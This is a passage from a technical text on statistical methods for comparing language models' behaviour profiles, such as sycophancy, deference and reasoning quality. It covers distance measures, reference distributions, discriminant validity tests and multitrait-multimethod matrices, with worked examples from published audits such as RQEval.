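S is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each dimension varies across models and how strongly each pair varies together. Using its inverse gives less weight to differences that are common among the models and more weight to unusual ones. Suppose two dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9. Two models that differ by one point in the same direction on both dimensions have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. If they differ by one point in opposite directions, the distance is 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases.

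Abdel-aty (1960), in *Techniques of Testing Similarity Between Profiles*, examined Mahalanobis distance as a way to compare profiles, but audits rarely have enough models to use it. The covariance matrix S has an inverse only if there are more models than dimensions, and a stable one only if there are many more, so Bosnjakovic's 18 models would not be enough for 18 dimensions. Mahalanobis distance also discounts differences that follow the usual correlations between dimensions. It can therefore shrink a difference the auditor wants to detect, such as when one model is worse than the others on every form of sycophancy.

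All of these measures start from averages, so they miss differences in how scores vary around an average. The *1-Wasserstein distance* compares whole distributions. It is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to move the scores in one distribution to turn it into the other. On a scale from 1 to 5,

W₁ = Σ |F(t) − G(t)|, for t = 1 to 4

where F(t) and G(t) are the shares of each model's scores at or below t. The two models from the earlier example, with sycophancy scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 4 across tax, benefits and health, have equal averages but a Wasserstein distance of 1.33. The measure ignores which score belongs to which domain, so a model that scored 4, 1 and 1 would be at distance 0 from the second model.

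Studies that compare models with survey respondents often use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* instead:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)]

P(t) and Q(t) are the shares of answer t in the two distributions. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so a shift from 1 to 2 counts as much as a shift from 1 to 5. Its value also changes if P and Q are swapped, and it becomes infinite if Q(t) is zero for any answer where P(t) is not.

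### Value priorities in 75 models

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, combined a measure of shape with a measure of distance. They asked 75 models, ten times each, to rate from 0 to 10 how important various qualities are to a well-functioning AI. The qualities covered six themes: ethics and responsibility, social good, performance, adaptive capacity, relational integration (building trust with users) and agency, in the strong sense of an AI that sets its own goals. The researchers also collected ratings from 376 people in the United States. They warn against treating the models' stated priorities as behaviour, but the same calculation would work on a profile of behaviour scores.

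They centred both the model's profile and the average human profile, then computed

fidelity = r × 1/(1 + RMSE)

The first factor measures agreement in shape. The second equals 1 if the centred profiles match exactly and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Their product is high only if a model's differences have both the right pattern and the right size.

Lau and colleagues centred the ratings because they were interested in relative priorities and expected the high ratings that people and models share to inflate similarity. Shared high ratings can inflate cosine similarity, but not the two measures they chose. Centring doesn't change r. In the RMSE, it removes the difference in average rating between models (8.08 across the six themes) and people (6.47), which would have made the models look less human. Calculated from the published average ratings, the second factor is 0.39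 with centring and 0.31 without it.

Fidelity ranged from 0.116 for Phi4-mini-reasoning to 0.575 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher. In the bottom quarter of models, the average correlation with the human profile was 0.933, but the distance factor was only 0.314. Most of these models exaggerated the human pattern. People rated the other five themes an average of 3.5 points above agency, compared with 8.94 points for the bottom quarter of models. Correlation alone would have missed this exaggeration. In the average ratings, a difference in spread accounts for about 93% of the squared distance between the centred profiles.

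Agency produces nearly all of the agreement between the model and human profiles. The Pearson correlation between the average model profile and the average human profile is 0.98 across all six themes, but 0.04 without agency. Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human ordering of values, but people rated adaptive capacity highest, while models placed it fourth. The Spearman correlation, which gives agency's large gap no extra weight, is 0.49 across all six themes. As long as agency stays at the bottom of both profiles, the Pearson correlation would be at least 0.95 however the models' other five ratings were rearranged. Individual models may match the human order better than their average does, but a shape score of 0.93 is weak evidence that they do.

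The same problem can arise in behaviour audits. If every model scores high on one dimension and low on the rest, all their profiles will correlate strongly. Subtracting the average profile of all models before computing the correlations would leave only each model's differences from that average.

The distance factor also depends on the units of the scale. Recording the same answers from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 would cut the bottom quarter's RMSE from 2.22 to 0.222 and raise its distance factor from 0.31 to 0.82. Fidelity scores from studies that use different scales are therefore not comparable. Lau and colleagues say they have not yet validated the combined score against any outcome, and they report both factors alongside it.

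### Links between one model's answers

A model can match people's average answer to every question without matching the links between their answers. People who want religion to play a larger part in society may, for example, be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposed the *self-correlation distance* to capture such links. It compares two complete sets of column correlations:

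D = √Σ(r_jk(model) − r_jk(human))²

where r_jk is the correlation between the answers to questions j and k, and the sum covers all pairs of questions. For people, the correlation runs across respondents. For a model, it runs across repeated runs of the questionnaire, each of which Libovický treats as one respondent.

In one study, four small open-weight models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Mistral 7B came closest to the average answers of people in the United States when it reasoned before answering and sampled its responses at random. The mean squared difference from those averages, on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.022, similar to the difference between two Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the six national populations in the study were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. These distances can be compared only with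 one another, because the published values involve some rescaling of the formula.

Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated than those of the US respondents. The overall strength of its correlations, measured by applying the same formula to a single set, was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for the respondents. Libovický's results don't fully support his conclusion that all the tested models impose more rigid patterns than people do. When Llama 3 answered in English with a number only, its correlations had an overall strength of 0.90, weaker than those of the US respondents, yet its distance from them was 1.26. The distance shows that two patterns differ, but not which is more rigid. The same Llama 3 setup was 0.93 from the Chinese respondents, which is within the range for two human populations.

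Treating runs as respondents is a large assumption because runs of one model differ through random sampling of words, whereas people's differences reflect their lives and beliefs. At temperature 0, the setting Bosnjakovic used, runs would have almost no variation to correlate.

### Distances between raw responses

Researchers can also compare models without scoring any behaviour. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks and collected one response to each prompt from each model. They used a separate model to turn each response into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. They measured the distance between models in three ways.

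The first was the average Euclidean distance between two models' responses to the same prompt:

D(m, m′) = (1/N) Σ ‖E_m[i] − E_m′[i]‖

where E_m[i] is the embedding of model m's response to prompt i and N is the number of prompts. The second started from the same 10,000 distances for each pair of models, but used principal component analysis to find the weighting of prompts that best separated the pairs, and gave each pair a single score on it.

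The third, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, ignores which response belongs to which prompt. For each model, Qiao and colleagues recorded how dissimilar its own responses were to one another, using 256 prompts because the calculation is expensive. They then searched for the matching π between two models' responses that made these internal patterns agree best:

D = min over π of Σ (C_m[a, b] − C_m′[c, d])² π_ac π_bd

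C_m[a, b] is the dissimilarity between responses a and b of model m. Two models could have a small discrepancy even if they give quite different answers, as long as their answers vary in the same way.

Three patterns held under all three distances between models. Models from the same family tended to be close together, the 2019 model GPT-2 was far from everything else, and later models were closer than earlier ones to models from other families. The family pattern was strongest with the average distance, where a model's nearest neighbour came from its own family in 21 of 32 cases, compared with 17 for the weighted score and 14 for Gromov–Wasserstein. The paper's abstract also lists as a shared finding that several recent reasoning models produced compact sets of responses, but compactness is a property of each model's own responses and doesn't depend on any of the three distances.

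Qiao and colleagues repeated the first construction with three other embedding models, and the ranking of pairs by distance correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the original, so the results are not specific to one embedding model. The decline over time is harder to interpret because the two most isolated models, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, are both among the earlier releases and so contribute to the trend.

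Embeddings also miss much of how a response is written. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models from five families with 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, structure and style. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%. But of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed models moving further apart, including one that matches content sentence by sentence (up 9.6%). Whether models are converging therefore depends on what the researcher measures. The distance between two models' raw responses also can't show whether either model is sycophantic or which is more so.

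### When a similarity counts as high

The smallest distance between any two models in Qiao and colleagues' data was about 6.8, between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini. To judge whether that is large, we need to know how far apart two runs of the same model would be, since models usually choose words partly at random. If two runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo were also 6.8 apart, this measure could not distinguish the two models. Qiao and colleagues collected one response per prompt, and they acknowledge that their distances include variation between runs.

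To interpret such a value, an auditor needs a *reference distribution*, meaning the values the same measure takes when the answer is known. Rerunning a single model gives one, because any distance between the runs is noise. Shuffling the labels gives another, which shows the values to expect if the labels carried no information. With Qiao and colleagues' family sizes, about 5 of 32 models would have a nearest neighbour from their own family if the family labels were shuffled. The lowest of the three results, 14, is well above that.

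A poorly chosen reference can make almost any similarity look high. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give nearly interchangeable answers to open-ended prompts. The original study counted two responses as converging if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8, and compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Embeddings contain negative numbers, so their cosines are not forced towards 1 as those of behaviour scores are, and the unrelated pairs had a median cosine of only about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore collected pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and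 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

Qiu and colleagues used two references at once. They collected at least 30 responses per prompt from each of 18 models and calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

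where D_intra is the average distance between responses from one model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between responses from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between randomly paired responses. N is 1 if different models are as alike as reruns of one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs. For embeddings, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N was 0.905. For the phrases that open a response, N was only 0.115.

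The score of 0.905 depends heavily on the random pairs, most of which contain responses to different prompts. Responses from different models were 74% further apart than reruns were, so the models do not appear interchangeable. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking of their measures and report the raw distances next to it.

For behaviour profiles, the rerun has to vary whatever the auditor wants to generalise over. If the reference is reruns of the same items at temperature 0, almost any two models would seem different. To get a better reference, the auditor can split the items at random into two halves, compute one model's profile from each half and measure the distance between the two profiles. Repeating this over many random splits gives a distribution of distances that arise from the choice of items alone. Two models differ credibly if the distance between them, also calculated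 from half the items each, is larger than nearly all the distances in that distribution.

A reference matters most for correlations based on few cases. With only three dimensions, two unrelated profiles of normally distributed scores have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 two thirds of the time, so the −0.5 between A and C could easily be chance. The same applies to correlations between columns. If the tax authority's auditor shuffled the ten models' deference scores but left their sycophancy scores in place, any real link between the two dimensions would disappear, yet about one shuffle in 20 would typically still produce a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63.

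## Testing whether the dimensions differ from one another

Auditors usually cite low correlations between scores as evidence that behavioural dimensions are distinct. But noisy scores or a mistake in the scoring code can also produce a low correlation, and two formulas that share a component can produce a high one. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor chooses which cases to correlate, calculates the correlations with intervals, corrects them for unreliability, holds other variables constant and then fits a model of the underlying factors.

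RQEval is a framework for scoring how language models reason. Its developers published the same analysis before and after correcting their scoring code, with very different results. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) put 975 questions to seven models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash down to Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: 250 arithmetic word problems, 225 multiple-choice questions, 250 yes/no questions and 250 items they wrote themselves. Each model received six scores between 0 and 1.

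| Dimension | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of questions with a correct final answer |
| Consistency | How often three runs of the same question give the same answer |
| Robustness | Share of correct answers after rewording, counting only questions the model first got right |
| Coherence | Absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps, as rated by a separate model |
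| Efficiency | A combination of correctness and short responses |
| Stability | Similarity in meaning between the reasoning in three runs |

These dimensions describe reasoning rather than failures such as sycophancy, but the developers intend them for the same kind of decision. The developers combine the six scores with different weights for settings such as medical triage or legal work, and rank the models for each setting.

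### Choosing the cases

Şenol and colleagues correlated the dimensions across 28 cases, one for each combination of model and dataset. Correctness and consistency correlated at 0.16 across these cases, but at −0.46 across the seven models when each model's published average over datasets is used. The 28 cases also include differences between datasets, so an easy dataset that raises every model's scores on both dimensions pushes the correlation up. A buyer who wants to know whether an accurate model will also be consistent needs the correlation across models.

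A researcher can also look for distinct dimensions within a single model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four models a 13-item questionnaire on product recommendations, covering usefulness, ease of use and the intention to buy. Ordinary reruns hardly varied, so the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model answer the rest in light of all the previous answers. This produced many different sets of answers per model, and Li and colleagues report satisfactory discriminant validity. But all the variation within a model started from random answers the researchers supplied. The result suggests that each model groups related questions together. It can't show whether usefulness and ease of use vary separately from one model to the next, which an audit comparing models would have to establish.

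### What correcting the code did to the correlations

The table gives all 15 correlations from both versions of the RQEval analysis, with the 95% intervals from the corrected one.

| Pair | Original r | Corrected r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness–consistency | 0.160 | 0.928 | 0.864 to 0.972 |
| Correctness–efficiency | 0.787 | 0.917 | 0.832 to 0.964 |
| Consistency–efficiency | 0.494 | 0.874 | 0.744 to 0.956 |
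| Robustness–stability | 0.718 | 0.637 | 0.321 to 0.821 |
| Consistency–robustness | −0.091 | 0.634 | 0.400 to 0.805 |
| Correctness–robustness | 0.783 | 0.627 | 0.321 to 0.815 |
| Correctness–stability | 0.427 | 0.573 | 0.320 to 0.754 |
| Robustness–efficiency | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.269 to 0.778 |
| Efficiency–stability | 0.479 | 0.548 | 0.278 to 0.750 |
| Consistency–stability | 0.139 | 0.458 | 0.242 to 0.645 |
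| Coherence–efficiency | 0.040 | 0.001 | −0.336 to 0.360 |
| Consistency–coherence | 0.281 | −0.054 | −0.413 to 0.324 |
| Correctness–coherence | −0.172 | −0.083 | −0.435 to 0.291 |
| Robustness–coherence | −0.312 | −0.229 | −0.586 to 0.157 |
| Coherence–stability | −0.318 | −0.262 | −0.638 to 0.119 |

In the original version, 11 of the 15 pairs had correlations below 0.50 in absolute value, and the researchers concluded that the dimensions were largely non-redundant. After the correction, only six pairs were below 0.50, and five of those involved coherence.

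Most of the change comes from consistency. The original code compared the full text of the responses, so two runs that both answered 12 could count as disagreeing if their explanations were worded differently. Under this code, all seven models scored between 0.37 and 0.45. The scores on yes/no questions were a warning sign, because a model that flipped a coin would agree with itself half the time. Every model scored below 0.5 on these questions, and five of the seven scored between 0.333 and 0.336. The corrected code extracts the final answer and puts it into a standard form before comparing runs.

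A score that barely responds to the behaviour it is meant to measure will correlate weakly with everything else, and so will look distinct. The original consistency score passed the test for discriminant validity partly because it was a poor measure of consistency. The interval for its correlation with correctness ran from −0.227 to 0.503, well below the corrected value of 0.928, because such intervals account for chance variation between cases but not for scoring mistakes.

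The correction would also have changed a buyer's choice between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 for legal work. With the original scores and the weights for legal work, GPT-4o-mini ranked second and DeepSeek-V3 fifth, the reverse of their order on correctness alone. Şenol and colleagues presented this reversal as a reason to score six dimensions. With the corrected scores, DeepSeek-V3 ranks second for legal work and GPT-4o-mini fifth, and six of the seven sets of weights produce the same ranking of all seven models.

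### Where the remaining overlap comes from

Some of the overlap follows from arithmetic. Efficiency for a single question is

e = 2c(1 − T) / (c + 1 − T)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and T is the length of the response on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer always scores 0. A model's efficiency is therefore its correctness multiplied by a figure for how short its correct responses are. Suppose that this second figure has nothing to do with correctness and varies between models half as much, in proportion. Efficiency and correctness would still correlate at about 0.89. The observed 0.917 is thus hardly evidence that accurate models are also economical, and an auditor who wants to know would do better to report the length of correct responses by itself.

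Robustness also depends on correctness in a less obvious way. A model that knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest gets 40% right, half of them by luck. After rewording, it keeps the answers it knows and a quarter of the lucky ones, so its robustness, the share of correct answers it keeps, is 62.5%. A model that knows 80% of the answers would score about 96% by the same calculation. The weaker model appears much more fragile even though rewording doesn't affect what either model knows.

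Correctness and consistency have different formulas, but both rely on the same step to extract the final answer. If a model often writes its answers in a form that the software misreads, it can lose points on both. Şenol and colleagues attribute the 0.928 mainly to this shared step. An auditor could check this by having people read the final answers in a sample of responses, or by using separately written extraction software for each score. Calculating correctness from one half of the questions and consistency from the other would help less, because odd formatting would affect both halves.

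Part of the correlation between accuracy and consistency probably reflects the models' behaviour. A model that knows an answer tends to give it every time, while one that guesses gives different answers. High accuracy also forces high consistency. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each run of a question, two runs agree at least 81% of the time. The two scores can differ much only where a model is often wrong, because it may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each run. This difference would matter to a tax authority, since a helpline that gives every caller the same wrong answer is harder to catch than one that contradicts itself. Consistency on wrongly answered questions would therefore be more informative than consistency overall.

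### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in the scores pulls a correlation towards zero. The standard correction is

r_corrected = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

where r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two scores. To estimate a reliability, the auditor can split a dimension's items into halves, correlate the two halves across models (call this h) and calculate 2h/(1 + h), which adjusts for each half being shorter than the full test. If sycophancy and deference to authority correlate at 0.50 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.77. What looked like a moderate link between two behaviours is then fairly close to one behaviour measured twice with a lot of noise.

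The correction can matter even when reliability is good. If RQEval's correctness and consistency scores each had a reliability of 0.93, their correlation would rise from 0.928 to 0.998. Coherence might correlate weakly with the other dimensions because it is noisy. If its reliability were 0.5 and that of correctness were 0.95, the correction would change their correlation only from −0.083 to −0.12, but would widen the interval to between −0.63 and 0.42. Short responses can also score high on coherence because they contain few steps that could contradict one another. Phi-2 scored 0.974 on coherence for the yes/no questions but answered 52.4% of them correctly. A score that rewards brevity could be unrelated to correctness even if it doesn't measure coherence well.

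The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If one judge model misreads a response and marks it down on both sycophancy and deference, the shared error raises the correlation, and the correction then magnifies that increase. Corrected values sometimes exceed 1, which shows that an assumption has failed or that the sample is too small. The formula also could not have fixed the original consistency score, because comparing full texts might give very similar results each time, so the score's reliability could already have been high.

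### Holding correctness constant

A *partial correlation* shows how closely two variables are related after removing what a third one predicts about each:

r_xy|z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

For robustness (x), efficiency (y) and correctness (z), the corrected RQEval values give

(0.566 − 0.627 × 0.917) / √[(1 − 0.627²)(1 − 0.917²)] ≈ −0.029

Once correctness is known, robustness adds almost no information about efficiency. Controlling for correctness also reduces the correlation between consistency and efficiency from 0.874 to 0.153, and the correlation between consistency and robustness from 0.634 to 0.179. Şenol and colleagues conclude that these pairs overlap because each score depends on correctness, not because the two scores duplicate each other.

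That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't make consistency or efficiency distinct from correctness. Correctness alone accounts for 86% of the variation in consistency and 84% of the variation in efficiency, so the partial correlation between consistency and efficiency describes only the small remainder, which includes noise. Controlling for correctness with the same formula still leaves a correlation of about 0.44 between robustness and stability, a pair for which the researchers give no partial correlation. They attribute that link to a shared reliability of behaviour, which may be right, but model size could also raise both.

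A partial correlation can't show why the third variable matters. Correctness is part of the efficiency formula here, but in another audit it might be a cause of both behaviours or a result of them, and the partial correlation would be calculated the same way. The estimate is also imprecise. Even if all 28 cases were independent, the 95% interval around −0.029 would run from about −0.40 to 0.35.

### Factors and the criteria built on them

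*Factor analysis* asks how many underlying sources of variation would explain the whole set of correlations. Suppose the tax authority's auditor divides the sycophancy items into three sets, does the same with the deference items, and scores each set separately. The analysis then treats each of the six scores as

x = λF + e

where F is an unobserved factor, λ (the *loading*) is how strongly the score depends on it, and e is everything else. Exploratory factor analysis lets the data suggest how many factors there are and which scores belong to which. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a stated structure, such as one factor for sycophancy and one for deference, and estimates how well it fits and how strongly the factors correlate. Because the model separates e from F, the correlation between factors is already corrected for random error. If a single factor fits the six scores about as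 well as two, the auditor has little reason to report two behaviours.

Two dimensions in such a model pass the *Fornell–Larcker criterion* if each factor's *average variance extracted* is larger than the squared correlation between the two factors. The average variance extracted is the mean of the squared loadings on a factor when all scores have a standard deviation of 1.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022) show in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that this rule can give perverse results. If all loadings are 0.72 and the factors correlate at 0.75, the average variance extracted is 0.518 and the squared correlation is 0.563, so the dimensions fail. If the loadings are 0.92 and the factors correlate at 0.91, the figures are 0.846 and 0.828, so the dimensions pass although they are much harder to tell apart. The average variance extracted is an average reliability, and measuring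 two constructs more precisely does not make them more different. Many researchers also wrongly use the squared correlation between the raw scores, which random error makes smaller, so their version of the test rarely finds a problem.

The *heterotrait–monotrait ratio* needs only the correlations between the item sets:

HTMT = r̄_between / √(r̄_within1 · r̄_within2)

The numerator is the average correlation between sets from different dimensions, and the denominator is the geometric mean of the average correlations between sets from the same dimension. If the average correlation is 0.30 among sycophancy sets, 0.40 among deference sets, and 0.30 between the two groups, the ratio is 0.30/√(0.30 × 0.40), or about 0.87. Rönkkö and Cho prove that the ratio is a correlation corrected for unreliability, with the reliability estimated on the assumption that all the sets measure their dimension equally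 well. Although its name recalls Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, the ratio cannot detect method variance when an auditor calculates it from a single method.

Rönkkö and Cho prefer the factor correlation from a confirmatory factor analysis, with its confidence interval, because it requires fewer assumptions. The estimate still depends on specifying the factor model correctly. If some sycophancy items also measure deference and the factor model leaves out that link, the estimated correlation between the two factors will be too high.

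These tests need far more cases than most audits have. In *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)*, Kuutila, Ralph and colleagues (2025) tested a questionnaire that separates attitudes to technical tools from attitudes to how teams organise their work. They used half of their 225 software professionals to find two factors and the other half to confirm the structure. The Fornell–Larcker criterion, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio and a comparison of models then all supported two dimensions. A two-factor model of six scores has 13 unknown quantities: six loadings, six error variances and one correlation. Seven language models are too few to estimate them. Eighteen are also too few to test properly whether a general factor underlies the 14 failure dimensions in Bosnjakovic's audit.

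Şenol and colleagues sorted their dimensions into two layers, one scored from final answers and the other from the reasoning text. The second layer consists of coherence and stability, which correlate at −0.262. The layers sensibly describe where the scores come from, but coherence and stability show no sign of sharing a factor.

### Why no cut-off settles the matter

Common cut-offs for the heterotrait–monotrait ratio are 0.85 and 0.90, so the invented value of 0.87 would fail the first and pass the second. The original RQEval analysis used a cut-off of 0.50. It accepted consistency and efficiency, at 0.494, as adequately separate and flagged robustness and efficiency, at 0.521, as moderately related. The intervals for the two pairs overlap almost entirely (0.149 to 0.732 and 0.184 to 0.749), so the data do not justify treating them differently.

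A better cutoff wouldn't solve this, because some constructs should correlate more strongly than others. Sycophancy and deference to authority could be separate behaviours and still correlate at 0.8, since both involve yielding to someone. The same correlation between sycophancy and false balance would be surprising and need explaining. Rönkkö and Cho therefore define discriminant validity without a fixed cutoff. After correction for measurement error, the correlation must be low enough for the measures to be regarded as measuring distinct constructs. Researchers have to judge what is low enough and give reasons, ideally before seeing the results. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed articles from three leading research journals and found that every study that tested discriminant validity had treated it as a yes-or-no matter.

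Coston also finds no principled threshold for such correlations. For algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, Coston proposes a test that does not need one. It compares how well the algorithm predicts the intended outcome with how well it predicts an outcome it is not supposed to track. The test requires evidence of distinctness, and a failure to find it is inconclusive. In an example on university admissions, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. An auditor could similarly check whether a sycophancy score predicts human judgements of sycophancy in new conversations better than it predicts judgements of deference. Collecting those human judgements would be expensive.

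### How many models the test needs

Researchers often treat a non-significant correlation between two dimensions as a sign that they are distinct. This assumes distinctness when researchers should have to show it, and the fewer models a study includes, the more likely it is to miss a real correlation. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.55, so the true value could be slightly negative or high enough to cast doubt on whether the dimensions are distinct.

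Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, interprets such a result more carefully. Şenol reused RQEval's scores to test whether consistency, coherence or stability early in a conversation predicted a wrong final answer. Three models worked through 48 maths problems, receiving the information one turn at a time. After adjustment for the model, the turn, the information revealed so far and the length of the conversation, all three partial correlations with failure were close to zero, with corrected p-values of 1.0. Şenol nevertheless concludes that small associations cannot be ruled out, noting that consistency could be measured on only 29 of the problems.

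An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof where it belongs. The auditor first sets a bound, for example 0.5, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true correlation is at least that large in either direction. This succeeds at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The number of models required, using a standard approximation, is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) / (atanh 0.5 − atanh ρ)]² + 3

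where ρ is the true correlation, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 to an 80% chance of success. The function atanh converts correlations to a scale on which their sampling error is nearly constant. If the true correlation is 0.2, the auditor needs about 55 independent models. If it is 0.4, closer to the bound, the number rises to about 395.

RQEval's six low correlations look like weaker evidence of distinct dimensions by this standard. Only three of the published 95% intervals, those for coherence with correctness, consistency and efficiency, lie entirely within ±0.5. The intervals also treat the 28 cases as independent, although Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. Each model appears four times and each dataset seven times. A model that writes unusually short responses will probably do so on all four datasets, so its fourth appearance adds much less information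 than a new model would.

For two dimensions that are in fact unrelated, the effective number of cases is roughly

n_eff = 28 / (1 + 3·a_x·a_y + 6·b_x·b_y)

where a is the share of a dimension's variation that lies between models and b the share that lies between datasets, with x and y marking the two dimensions. The 3 and the 6 are there because each case shares its model with three others and its dataset with six. If all the variation lies between models, the 28 cases are worth 7. If models and datasets each account for 40% of the variation in both dimensions, they are worth between 11 and 12. The interval for correctness and coherence would then run from about −0.64 to 0.53, and the pair would no longer pass.

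Small samples estimate high correlations more precisely than low ones. With only seven independent cases, the 0.928 correlation between correctness and consistency would have an interval from about 0.58 to 0.99, and even the lower end would indicate considerable overlap. A small audit can therefore show that two dimensions overlap but can rarely show that they are distinct.

Models from the same family raise the same problem because they share training data and methods. If a sample has three models from each of six developers, and half the variation in each of two dimensions lies between developers, the 18 models provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. That split is plausible because Bosnjakovic found about as much variation within developers as between them. Adding five more versions of a model already in the sample would improve the test only slightly.

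To get more realistic intervals, the auditor can resample whole models instead of single cases. For RQEval, this means drawing seven models at random with replacement, keeping each model's four datasets together, recalculating the correlation and repeating this thousands of times. If the sample contains several models from each developer, the auditor should draw whole families. With only seven models, however, the intervals still tend to be too narrow. As a simple further check, the auditor can leave out one model at a time. In the averages from RQEval's original version, correctness and coherence correlate at −0.43 across the seven models, but at only −0.19 without Phi-2.

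### When correlated dimensions still deserve separate scores

Even if two normally distributed dimensions correlate at 0.917, two randomly chosen models will rank in opposite orders on them about 13% of the time. A buyer chooses between particular models, so these reversals may matter more than the overall correlation.

In RQEval's corrected results, DeepSeek-V3 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on correctness (0.719 to 0.674) and robustness (0.927 to 0.914), but Gemini leads on efficiency (0.582 to 0.540). With the weights for small devices, where efficiency counts for half, Gemini moves ahead of DeepSeek by 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 overtakes Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.460 to 0.459. Şenol and colleagues argue that correctness alone would hide such differences, but caution that the reversals rest on small gaps and that they ran no significance tests between models.

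A bigger problem with using these figures to choose a model for a small device is that RQEval scales response lengths within each model's own results. A model whose responses run from 100 to 200 tokens (the units of text that models process) can get the same efficiency score as one whose responses run from 500 to 1,000. Gemini's lead therefore doesn't show that it would take less computation to run than DeepSeek-V3. Reporting the dimensions separately is justified in principle here, but the buyer would need the actual token counts.

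The better case for separate scores comes from Şenol's second experiment, in which models tracked budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns. When the models could see the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions had not become harder. Consistency and coherence fell far less, and stability rose. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete consistency and stability scores, so the pattern may not be general. It does show that, although consistency and correctness correlate at 0.928 across models and datasets, correctness can fall much further than consistency within a single model as a conversation goes on. A model can keep repeating a wrong total from its history, so anyone who used consistency as a stand-in for correctness would miss the failure.

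RQEval's balanced ranking weights its six dimensions equally, so the four that depend on final answers make up two thirds of the total weight. An auditor can publish all six scores and still count overlapping dimensions as one in the combined score.

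## Separating the dimension from the way it is measured

Correcting for noise or controlling for correctness doesn't remove method variance from the correlation between two dimensions. To estimate that variance, the auditor has to measure each dimension in at least two ways. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the resulting correlations.

### Two dimensions, two methods

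Suppose the tax authority's auditor tests 60 models for sycophancy and overconfidence. For each dimension, every model answers forced-choice items and open questions, and a judge model rates the open answers. Each model then has four scores, which the auditor correlates across models. The figures are invented.

| | Sycophancy, forced choice | Overconfidence, forced choice | Sycophancy, judge-rated | Overconfidence, judge-rated |
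|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, forced choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Overconfidence, forced choice | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, judge-rated | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Overconfidence, judge-rated | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.35 | (0.75) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. The bold values are *convergent correlations*, between scores for the same dimension measured by different methods (*monotrait-heteromethod* in Campbell and Fiske's terms). The values 0.30 and 0.35 are correlations between different dimensions measured by the same method (*heterotrait-monomethod*), and 0.20 and 0.15 are correlations between different dimensions measured by different methods (*heterotrait-heteromethod*).

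Write S and O for the two dimensions, 1 for forced choice and 2 for judge rating. For sycophancy, Campbell and Fiske's comparisons are:

1. r(S₁, S₂) > 0
2. r(S₁, S₂) > r(S₁, O₂) and r(S₁, S₂) > r(O₁, S₂)
3. r(S₁, S₂) > r(S₁, O₁) and r(S₁, S₂) > r(S₂, O₂)

The two measures of sycophancy must agree closely enough to be useful. They must also agree more than measures that differ in both dimension and method, and more than measures of different dimensions that share a method. Sycophancy meets all three requirements, since its correlation of 0.65 is higher than the 0.15 and 0.20 in the first comparison and the 0.30 and 0.35 in the second. Overconfidence, at 0.60, meets them too. Campbell and Fiske added a fourth requirement, that the dimensions show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the researcher uses, but checking it takes at least three dimensions.

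In a second matrix, the method dominates:

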